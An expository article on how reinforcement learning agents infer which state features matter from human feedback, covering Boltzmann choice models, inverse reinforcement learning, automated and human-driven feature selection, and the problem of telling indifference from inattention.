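# Learning which features matter from human feedback in reinforcement learning

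## What does it mean for a feature to matter to an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. An engineer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward. For many everyday tasks nobody can write that rule well, so the agent has to infer it from people's demonstrations of the task, their corrections, their comparisons between two behaviours, where they look, or what they say. Much of this inference is working out which aspects of the situation the feedback is about.

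Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past an open laptop and an apple. The person teaching it cares about the angle of the cup and how close the cup comes to the laptop, but not about the apple. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a simulated scene of this kind. Four quantities matter in it: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, its distance from the laptop and its distance from a person. Four objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) do not matter. A robot that starts without this knowledge can learn it only from the person's behaviour.

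### From a scene to a reward

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the apple. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip across the table. In the standard formalism, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

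A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state or of a whole behaviour, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the laptop. Work on robots commonly assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Here φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of *reward weights*, one number per feature, which set how strongly and in which direction each feature counts. Adding up each feature over all the states in a trajectory and applying the same weights gives the trajectory's score. In the coffee example, the uprightness of the cup and the distance to the laptop get positive weights, and the distance to the apple gets a weight of zero. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) writes the reward for a mug-carrying robot in this way and treats θ as known only to the person. θ differs between people and can change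 from day to day for the same person.

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units. If an engineer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, the weight shrinks a hundredfold but the preferred behaviour stays the same. Losey and colleagues therefore scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. Only a weight of zero means the same thing in any unit.

A weighted sum also cannot value anything that no feature measures. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, recall a textbook case, a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dust it collects. Its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, since no feature records dust added to the floor. An overlong list of features has its own cost, because the learner may latch on to irrelevant ones. The same authors put both demands into one score for a robot's set of features:

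score = −min over F of Σ ‖F φ(robot) − φ(person)‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

The first term measures how well a linear map F can reconstruct the features the person has in mind from the robot's features, summed over situations. The second subtracts a penalty λ for every feature on the robot's list. A list therefore scores well if it captures what the person cares about and includes few other features.

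### Three meanings of relevance

Researchers call a feature "relevant" in at least three senses, and they often switch between them. A feature is relevant to *the person's action* if knowing its value helps predict what the person will do. It is relevant to *the person's reward* if its weight in θ is not zero. It is relevant to *the agent's decision* if changing it, with everything else fixed, would change what the agent does.

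All three usually hold at once for the angle of the cup. The person keeps the cup level in every demonstration and cares that it is level, and a well-trained robot straightens it when it tips.

Other features can predict a person's movements without mattering to the person. Suppose the apple lay right beside the laptop in every lesson. Distance to the apple would then predict the person's movements about as well as distance to the laptop does, even though it has no weight in the person's reward. The angle of the robot's elbow also predicts the next movement well, because the arm has to continue from wherever it is, but few people care about that angle.

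A feature can also matter to a person but barely show in their actions. In the opening example of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person guides a robot arm past a laptop while concentrating on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions. The arm's distance from the laptop is part of the person's reward, but controlling everything at once is hard, so the distance varies between demonstrations. The robot trained on these demonstrations later passes uncomfortably close to the laptop, so the feature doesn't properly influence the robot's decisions either.

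*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the toy example of a self-driving vehicle that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. Suppose the vehicle follows the arrow and ignores the distance. It meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". An observer who saw only the distances could predict both turns, because 10 always goes with right and 2 with left. The distance predicts the behaviour perfectly but does not influence it. The same would be true of a human driver, so recordings of a person's actions cannot by themselves establish which features the person was using.

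Beechey and colleagues also distinguish what changes a decision from what changes its result. In their example, each action subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10. Two equally long roads lead from the first junction to the destination, so the vehicle scores 8 points whichever way it turns. The arrow there determines the turn but doesn't affect the score. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, and having to guess would lower the vehicle's expected score from 9 points to 4. The reward gives the arrow no weight at either junction, so the arrow affects the score at the second only through where it leads the vehicle.

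The three senses call for different evidence. Records of a person's behaviour are evidence of whether a feature affects their actions. To infer whether it affects their reward, a learner also needs a model of how people choose. Only a test on the agent, such as altering the feature and observing what the agent does, can show whether the feature changes the agent's decisions.

### How feedback becomes evidence about the weights

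The usual model of how people choose is the *Boltzmann model*. It treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, and it makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

Here τ is the trajectory the person chose, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ they could have chosen, including τ. β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0, all trajectories are equally likely, whatever their reward. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the trajectory with the highest reward. In between, people sometimes choose worse trajectories, but the lower a trajectory's reward, the less often they choose it.

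Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this formula covers much more than demonstrations. To apply it, one specifies which options the person was choosing among and which robot behaviour each option stands for. For instance, switching a robot off counts as preferring what it has done so far, followed by standing still, to the trajectory it was about to complete. They also derived the exponential form from the assumption that a person's choices achieve, on average, a reward within some margin of the best available. The Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes nothing further (the maximum-entropy distribution), and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

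Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the set of options is a weak spot. Someone giving a demonstration doesn't list the alternatives, and a robot that guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. The single β is another weak spot because it implies that the person attends to every feature with equal care, which isn't true in the coffee demonstration.

When a person compares just two trajectories, A and B, the sum has only two terms. With β set to 1 the formula becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

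P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference in reward. Suppose two features have weights (1, 0.5), and their values are (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. A's reward is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and B's is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so under the formula, a person with these weights and β = 1 picks A about 62% of the time. A more consistent person, with β = 4, picks A about 88% of the time.

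Learning works backwards from choices to weights. The learner searches for weights that make the observed choices probable, or uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every candidate set of weights. Inferring a reward from observed behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, though researchers use the term mainly for learning from demonstrations. A *reward model* is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores behaviour and that engineers use to train or steer an agent. It need not be a weighted sum of named features. A neural network can compute the two scores directly from images or text, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies unchanged, but there is then no list of feature weights to read. Researchers still use weighted sums of named features. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) pairs a linear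 reward with the exponential choice rule for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and presses of the off switch.

The worked example also shows that a choice may not reveal which features matter. A has one unit more of the first feature and B has one unit more of the second, so the choice probabilities depend only on θ₁ − θ₂. A person with weights (0.5, 0) has the same difference of 0.5 as the person with weights (1, 0.5) and would also choose A 62% of the time, even though the second feature does not matter to them. Repeating the question would not distinguish the two people, but offering (0, 1) against (0, 0) would. The person with weights (1, 0.5) would pick (0, 1) 62% of the time, and the other would be indifferent. A feature with the same value in both options does not affect the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with paths around a rug. If both paths end at the goal, the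 person's choice between them carries no information about whether they value reaching it.

When two features always vary together in the feedback, the learner can put the weight on the wrong one. In *causal confusion*, a learner relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real reason for the feedback. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who needs a big box and always prefers a large red one to a small blue one. A reward model that fits all these choices by colour may later favour a small red box over a large blue one.

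### Why relevance is worth learning

One reason to identify which features matter is that the agent then has fewer states to learn about. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 states, but an agent that can safely ignore five of those features has only 32 to learn about. A description that keeps some features and drops the rest is called a *state abstraction*. In *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*, Cobo, Zang and colleagues inferred one from human demonstrations and then let the agent learn by reinforcement within it. They report that this was more than ten times as sample-efficient as using the demonstrations directly as training examples.

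Learning the reward also affects how a robot behaves in new situations. A robot that copies a person's actions also copies their mistakes, and it copes badly when the scene changes. Bobu and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, which aims to capture why a behaviour is desirable. That reason can carry over to scenes nobody demonstrated. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot that a person has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second table. But reward learning needs a model of how people choose and often a great deal of data. If the person's choices do not follow the Boltzmann model even roughly, the robot will carry an error over to the next scene.

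Weights on named features might also help explain a robot's behavior, because they translate easily into sentences such as "the arm swung wide because distance to the laptop counts for a lot". Bobu and colleagues list explainability among the aims of matching a robot's features to a person's. But such a sentence may not be true. The learned weight is an estimate of how much that distance matters to the person, and it explains the swing only if the robot's policy responds to the laptop in the way the weight implies. If an apple always lay beside the laptop during training, the robot could swing just as wide by avoiding the apple.

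## Can demonstrations show which features a person uses?

A direct way to look for the features a person uses is to record what they do and test which features help predict it. In 2011, Cobo and colleagues used this test to build a state abstraction in a method called Abstraction from Demonstration, in which the agent never copies the person's moves.

### Keeping what predicts the action

The recordings pair each state with the action the person took in it. A feature selector searches these pairs for a small set of features from which a classifier can still predict the actions. The agent then plays the game, collects rewards and estimates how good each action is in each state. It treats two states as the same if they agree on all the selected features.

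Cobo and colleagues tried two selectors. One, *greedy removal*, starts with the full list of features and trains a decision tree, which classifies through a series of tests on feature values. It tries leaving out each feature in turn, permanently drops the one whose absence lowers accuracy least, and repeats. Accuracy is measured as improvement over always guessing the most common action. The process stops when even the least harmful removal would lower accuracy by more than 2%, or leave it more than 10% below the full list's accuracy. Using 1% or 5% instead of 2% gave much the same features.

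*Correlation-based selection* picks features that each predict the action well but overlap little with one another. The researchers ran it separately on each teacher's recordings and kept the features it picked for at least half of the teachers, so a feature could not qualify because of one teacher's quirks alone.

Because the selector penalizes overlap, it tends to keep only one of two features that nearly duplicate each other. This hardly affects prediction, but the recordings cannot show which of the two the player used, so the list of selected features may be wrong about what the player was watching.

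### Frogger and Pong

The main test was a version of Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog up the screen past moving cars and water. Each feature recorded whether the grid cell at a given position relative to the frog contained water, a car heading left, a car heading right, or safe ground, or lay off the screen. Covering the whole screen from every position took 306 features, and a full table of action values could have needed about 10²¹⁵ entries.

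Fourteen people with no special expertise practised for three minutes and then played for ten. They got the frog across in 31% to 55% of their games. The researchers kept only the successful games and cut out pauses, which left 464 demonstrations containing 17,221 state-action pairs. They also repeated the experiment with just the 24 demonstrations of the best player. The success rates were:

| Player or method | All 464 demonstrations | Best player's 24 demonstrations |
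|---|---|---|
| Human players | 31–55% | 55% |
| Direct imitation with a decision tree | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Abstraction, greedy removal | 97.4% | 88.3% |
| Abstraction, correlation and voting | 97.0% | not applicable |

The selectors kept between 9 and 12 of the 306 features. After almost 1.7 million steps, reinforcement learning on all 306 had filled 19 gigabytes of memory and was still winning fewer than 0.2% of its games. The agent using only the selected features passed that win rate within 1,000 steps.

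These results are from 2011, and the imitator was a decision tree, so the margin is weak evidence about imitation today. The explanation Cobo and colleagues give for the margin is more relevant. A direct imitator has to choose the right action in every state, and it does poorly when players choose different but equally good actions. The selector only has to determine whether a feature helps at all, which takes much less data.

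Unlike the imitator, the agent received the game's own reward of 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 for dying and −1 for every other step. So the 97% shows that the short list was enough to play well once somebody had supplied a reward. It is weaker evidence that the players used those features. The researchers inspected the list and picked out five key cells, the two beside the frog and the three nearest in the row ahead. A sensible player would certainly look there, but the researchers did not check the list against the players' gaze or ask them about it. With the best player's recordings alone, the selector missed one of the five cells, which the researchers say caused the drop to 88.3%.

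Pong, a simple form of video tennis, was a cleaner test because it has only five features: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and its angle. The method used 23 recorded games to choose features, and it dropped the opponent's paddle height, which had not influenced the teacher's moves. That height takes 24 values, so dropping it left 24 times fewer states. The agent reached the maximum score of 60 after 59 games, whereas reinforcement learning with all five features took 2,554. Direct imitation averaged 15.7 points and the human teacher averaged 56.5.

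One list for a whole task can be too blunt. A driver attends closely to the car keys at the start and end of a trip and ignores them in between, an example from Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz (2012), in *Automatic Task Decomposition and State Abstraction from Demonstration*. Their method splits the state space into regions in which different features matter. It scores each feature by its *mutual information* with the action:

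I(F; A) = H(A) − H(A | F)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's action, and H(A | F) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature's value is known. In a game where a panda collects coloured balls, 13 features describe the state, but when the panda may take only red balls, the distance and angle of the nearest red ball are enough. With a limited number of recordings, the score is above zero even for a feature unrelated to the action, so the method sorts the scores and cuts the list at the largest gap.

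### Enough to act on, too little to learn from

The features that predict a good player's action are enough to represent good play, but an agent may still be unable to learn good play from them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms *bootstrap*, which means they set their estimate of an action's value to the reward just received plus their current estimate of the next state's value. This works if all states with the same description have the same value. Choosing features that predict the good player's action ensures only that those states have the same best action.

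An example close to one that Cobo and colleagues give shows how this goes wrong. An agent can step left or right. Stepping right takes it to state B, where moving forward earns 10 points. Stepping left takes it to state A, where moving forward only leads to B. Since forward is the best action in both A and B, the feature that distinguishes them does not help predict what a good teacher does there, and the selector drops it. If every step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, stepping right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and stepping left is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. But neither step earns an immediate reward, so a bootstrapping learner values each at 0.9 times the value of the merged state "A or B" and has no basis for choosing between them.

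Cobo and colleagues therefore used a Monte Carlo method, which plays each game to the end and averages the total reward that followed each action. This gives 9 and 8.1. They argue that with unlimited data the whole procedure performs at least as well as direct imitation. It may still miss the best strategy, because the agent cannot represent a strategy that depends on a feature no teacher used. They consider this usually an acceptable trade-off, because people tend to settle for simple strategies that are good enough.

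Another kind of abstraction avoids the problem by learning without the teacher. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains a compact description of the state to keep what predicts rewards and how the world changes. In its exact form, *bisimulation* merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states. A and B would stay separate, since moving forward earns points only in B. Bootstrapping is safe with such a description. But the method needs a reward signal from the start, and the description has to keep everything that affects the reward, whether or not people pay attention to it.

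### Asking people to pick the features

Cobo and colleagues considered asking users directly which features matter, but decided against it because it requires an interface for presenting the features and users who understand them. *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2018) tested asking people, using a robot that had to sort groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks. The robot could measure 84 features. Some described the object, such as its colour, size and weight. Others had nothing to do with the task, such as the positions of the robot's arm joints and the noise level in the room.

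Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group ticked the features the robot should use, and another ticked those it should ignore. The third group chose three example objects for each category, and an algorithm inferred the features from these examples. People in this group then also ticked features to use or to ignore. This gave five ways of finding out which features matter. The researchers then trained a classifier on each set of features and tested it on 1,000 images.

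With 12 training images, automatic selection was not significantly better than using all 84 features. The features that people had ticked as useful led to significantly fewer errors than automatic selection, the lists of features to ignore, or the example objects alone. They also led to fewer errors than the two mixed approaches, which had four or five people each, but that difference was not significant. With 100 images, the ticked features, the example objects and automatic selection all did about equally well. The researchers had expected people to communicate better through examples than through lists, but the result with 12 images was the opposite.

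In a follow-up, 48 people chose features for three other tasks. Their majority choices were close to the feature lists that earlier research had validated for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd. They were not close to the validated list for telling fire from smoke in thermal images, where the candidate features included the skewness of pixel intensities.

A 2016 pilot study by Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, had worse results. Online workers chose among 16 features for recognising groceries and for recognising bowls, cups, pitchers and plates from a dishwasher. Their choices did about as well as the automatic baselines for groceries, but worse on average than no selection at all for the dishwasher. When asked what was missing from the list, workers named features such as the presence of a handle, the material and the smell. Part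 of the difference between the two studies may be that the later study's list included features that were easy to rule out, such as the robot's elbow, whereas all 16 features in the pilot described the object or its position. Participants in the later study could also pick the objects up.

Sorting groceries is much simpler than acting over time, so these results apply only loosely to Frogger. Ticking a box also records which features a person believes are useful, and these may not be the ones that guide their actions. Still, when there are few examples and the features are easy to understand, asking people which features matter seems better than inferring them statistically.

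### From actions to reward weights

In Frogger, an engineer wrote the reward, and the demonstrations supplied only the features. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer the reward weights θ as well.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that an agent can do well by the person's standard without discovering what that standard is. Their argument rests on a policy's *feature expectations*, the amount of each feature it accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less:

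μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here π is the policy, φ(s₀) is the list of feature values in the first state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return of the policy is just θ·μ(π). Now suppose the agent's feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the person's. If the weight vector θ has length at most 1, the two returns satisfy

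|θ·μ(agent) − θ·μ(person)| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(agent) − μ(person)‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for every such θ, including the true one. So matching the features is enough.

In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. An engineer then either picks a policy from the collection or has the agent choose among the policies at random in suitable proportions.

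Knowing in advance which features matter reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng prove an upper bound on this number that grows slightly faster than the number of features. They also tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, each with a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when it was given the regions that carried rewards, even though it still had to learn the size of each reward.

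In a second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a car in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five, and most of the weights look sensible. Collisions got a weight of −0.077 in the careful style and +0.234 in an aggressive style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The aggressive style included no instruction about lanes, but the algorithm gave the right lane a weight of 0.058, the middle lane 0.049 and the left lane 0.009. The demonstrator had spent 47% of the time in the right lane, 47% in the middle and 6% in the left, perhaps because of where the cars were. Someone reading the weights would conclude that this driver disliked the left lane. Abbeel and Ng state that their theoretical guarantees apply only to the policy's performance, not to the weights.

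Imitating a person still does not require knowing their reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats that matching features is enough for imitation but does not determine θ, and adds that any list of features will miss things the expert cared about. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can lead to the same best policy.

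### Maximum entropy and a worked case

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching is ambiguous in two ways. Many sets of weights fit the same behaviour (with all weights at zero, any behaviour is optimal), and many mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals. They resolved the second ambiguity by choosing the most spread-out probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated totals. When actions have predictable results, this distribution is the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

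The learner then adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. For one demonstrated path τ, the logarithm of its probability is θ·φ(τ) − log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all paths. The slope of the first term is the path's own features. The slope of log Z is the average of the features over all paths, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Averaged over the demonstrations, this gives

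gradient = (average features in the demonstrations) − (average features the model expects)

If a feature's average is higher in the demonstrations than under the model, its weight goes up. Learning ends when the two averages match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then also applies.

Suppose two trajectories differ in only one feature, which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A demonstrator produces the first in 8 of 10 trials, so the feature's demonstrated average is 0.8. The model's predicted average is the probability it assigns to the first trajectory, 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is the feature's weight. At θ = 0 this is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight rises. The two averages are equal when exp(θ) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so θ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

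That figure depends on β. If the learner had assumed a more consistent person, with β = 2, the same ten trials would have given a weight of 0.69, because the data determine only the product of β and the weight. If the demonstrator had produced the first trajectory every time, no finite weight would have fit best, which is one reason practical methods penalise large weights.

If the feature is 1 in both trajectories, the demonstrations can't determine its weight. The demonstrated average and the expected average are both 1 whatever the weight, so the gradient is always zero and the weight stays at its initial value. Even when the feature varies, the learned weight can mislead. If the person chose each trajectory five times out of ten, the weight would be zero whether they were indifferent to the feature or failed to attend to it.

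The result also depends on which options the learner assumes the person is choosing between. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. A model of choices between whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses road by road gives 50% to the route with its own first road and 25% to each of the others. If a driver's trips did split 50–25–25, a learner using the road-by-road model would conclude that the driver is indifferent between the routes, while one using the whole-route model would conclude that the favoured route's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

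"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Twenty-two features described a route by its miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and by its number of turns of each kind. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for 7,403 other trips that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers actually took. Choosing the fastest route by expected travel time gave 72.4%, and the best road-by-road model gave 77.7%. The learned weights can be converted into seconds to estimate, for example, how much extra driving time these drivers would accept to avoid a left turn. But none of the features recorded the traffic at the time, so if drivers avoided a kind of road because they expected jams, the model could represent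 this only as a dislike of that kind of road.

### Letting an algorithm choose the features

In all of this work somebody had to write the list of features, and a long list with many irrelevant entries can ruin the result. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) compared several methods on a simulated highway. The expert in the "lawful" driving style averaged a speed of 2.41 units. The policy learned by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm averaged 1.05, the same as a random baseline. A method that could build new features but not discard old ones averaged 1.07, which the researchers blame on the number of irrelevant features.

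Levine and colleagues' own method averaged 2.31. It starts from a large collection of simple features and joins those relevant to the expert's behaviour into logical combinations, such as "driving fast *and* close to a police car". A weighted sum of the two features cannot express a preference for avoiding only this combination, since it would have to penalise driving fast everywhere or being close to a police car at any speed.

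In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, went further and learned a relevance score for each feature directly. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from the values at similar points. Here it predicts the reward of a state, and the similarity of two states x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = c × exp(−½ Σ ρᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

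where c is a constant and ρᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If ρᵢ is close to zero, two states that differ only in feature i must have almost the same reward. A penalty on the ρ values pushes them towards zero unless the demonstrations call for more. Unlike a reward weight, ρᵢ has no sign. It shows that the reward depends on a feature but not whether more of it is good or bad.

The researchers tested the method on grids of coloured objects, where only two of the colours affected the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations, it learned rewards as good as the true one, even as they added colours. Testing the learned rewards in new, randomly generated environments was more informative. On simulated highways, older methods did nearly as well as the new one where they had trained but much worse on new stretches of road, because they had learned rewards that fitted the demonstrations but used the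 wrong features. The same pattern appeared when people provided the demonstrations. Good performance in the training environment is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right features.

Both methods began with features that someone had listed. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) instead generates the candidates mechanically, taking every number in the state and every product of two of them, including squares. A state of four numbers therefore yields 14 candidates. Matching the averages of these features amounts to matching the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

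To choose among the candidates, they use the fact that in the maximum entropy model the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. They estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is from how often the expert visits states like those in it. Then they rank every feature by how strongly it correlates with that estimate, keep the top ones and fit weights to them in the usual way. The experts were trained agents, not people, on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height. These are the average scores under the true reward, where higher is better:

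| Task | All candidates | Hand-picked features | Automatic selection | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −220.8 | −214.1 | −216.8 | −157.0 |
| Pole on a cart | 114.7 | 92.9 | 454.9 | 500.0 |
| Two-link arm | −132.3 | −500.0 | −134.6 | −73.5 |

The researchers had refined the hand-picked features by trial and error, but those features still failed on two of the three tasks. Selecting features mattered most for the pole task, where using every candidate feature also failed, possibly because of chance correlations.

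The selected features may not be part of the expert's reward. For the pole, the true reward is one point for every step on which it stays upright, with no squares or products. The selected features describe the states in which a successful agent spends its time, and rewarding an agent for being in those states happens to produce good balancing. The ranking multiplies the probabilities of single states and ignores how one state leads to the next, so a state that is common because of gravity counts the same as one the expert sought out. It also scores features one at a time, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

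Recent work has reduced the computation needed for this inference but made the features harder to interpret. A robot arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the average the model expects has to be estimated from a sample. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses a small sample, generating each trajectory by solving a control problem instead of drawing it at random, and tuning how much each one counts. Other methods represent the whole reward with a neural network. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an early and influential version, in which the network learns to give expert demonstrations a low cost and other trajectories a higher one.

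*ConTraIRL* (2026) learns the features themselves, so no one has to list them in advance. One network encodes the information in a state that relates to the goal, and another encodes the information that relates to the dynamics, meaning how the body or surroundings respond to actions. A state earns more reward the more closely its two encodings match the expert's at the same phase of the task. The networks are trained to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, while the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. For a new combination of goal and dynamics, the method takes the goal encoding from demonstrations with that goal and the dynamics encoding from demonstrations with those dynamics. However, the individual entries of the encodings have no names.

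## How can a learner tell an unimportant feature from a neglected one?

A reward weight close to zero may mean that the person is indifferent to the feature, or that they care about it but paid it little attention while demonstrating. The demonstrations can look the same in both cases, but the robot should behave differently, because only someone who cares about the laptop will mind if the arm brushes past it.

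### Attention and weight appear only as a product

The single β of the usual Boltzmann model cannot describe someone who controls the cup carefully and the distance to the laptop carelessly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore give every feature its own coefficient:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and βᵢ measures how consistently the person's behaviour follows feature i. As with a single β, the learner can infer only the product of βᵢ and the feature's weight θᵢ from demonstrations.

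Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, by one unit. One person attends to this distance (β = 1) but does not care about it (θ = 0). Another cares about it (θ = 2) but is busy watching the cup (β = 0). The product βθ is zero for both, so each takes the farther path half the time. If the second person had been attending to the distance (β = 1), they would have taken the farther path 88% of the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two people, because the model assigns the same probabilities to their choices.

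Partial attention distorts the learner's estimate of how much features matter relative to each other. Suppose a person's weights are 1 for the upright cup and 2 for the distance to the laptop, and their coefficients are 1 and 0.25. The products are 1 and 0.5, so the learner concludes that the cup matters twice as much as the laptop, when it matters half as much. A single shared β doesn't cause this error, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves the best trajectory unchanged.

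Survey researchers call this problem *attribute non-attendance*. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, such as jobs with different pay and locations, and many respondents look at only some of these. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, argue that conventional statistical models often cannot separate ignoring an attribute from valuing it little, and so overstate how many people ignore it. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, the estimated share of respondents who ignored how long a vaccine protects fell by 36% once the model allowed preferences to differ between people. Under the same model, the estimated share who ignored the price was still 64%.

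Even a correct count of the people who ignore an attribute would not show why they ignore it. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* distinguishes respondents who find an attribute irrelevant from those who skip it to make a hard question easier, and calls for better models to separate attention from preference. In the meantime, it recommends questions in which the options share some attribute values, so that respondents have less to compare.

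### What behaviour can reveal at best

Even if a person attends to everything, their behaviour does not fully determine their reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy π under a choice model much like Boltzmann's:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, λ sets how random the person's choices are (it corresponds to 1/β), and γ is the discount factor. The function v assigns a value to each state, and for any choice of v, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries, but the policy has only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward.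 For example, someone who walks towards a door may enjoy the walk or want what is behind the door, and observing the walk alone doesn't show which.

A learner can tell an unimportant feature from a neglected one by watching the person in different situations. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward produced two policies, and the two situations differ enough in their dynamics or discount rates, the policies determine the reward up to an added constant. In the example, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown state values.

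*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of other kinds would reveal. It shows that noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If people choose the worse option less often the worse it is, their error rate reveals the size of the difference, whereas perfect answers reveal only the ranking. The paper also shows that the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned. But if the dynamics change and the reward depends on where an action leads, the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong for the affected actions and still fit all the original data.

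Both sets of results assume that the learner knows how the person turns a reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, and showed that for any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, the planner can ignore it and always produce that behaviour. If the reward is 1 for each action the person actually takes and 0 for all others, the planner can always take the action with the highest immediate reward. If that reward is negated, the planner can always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

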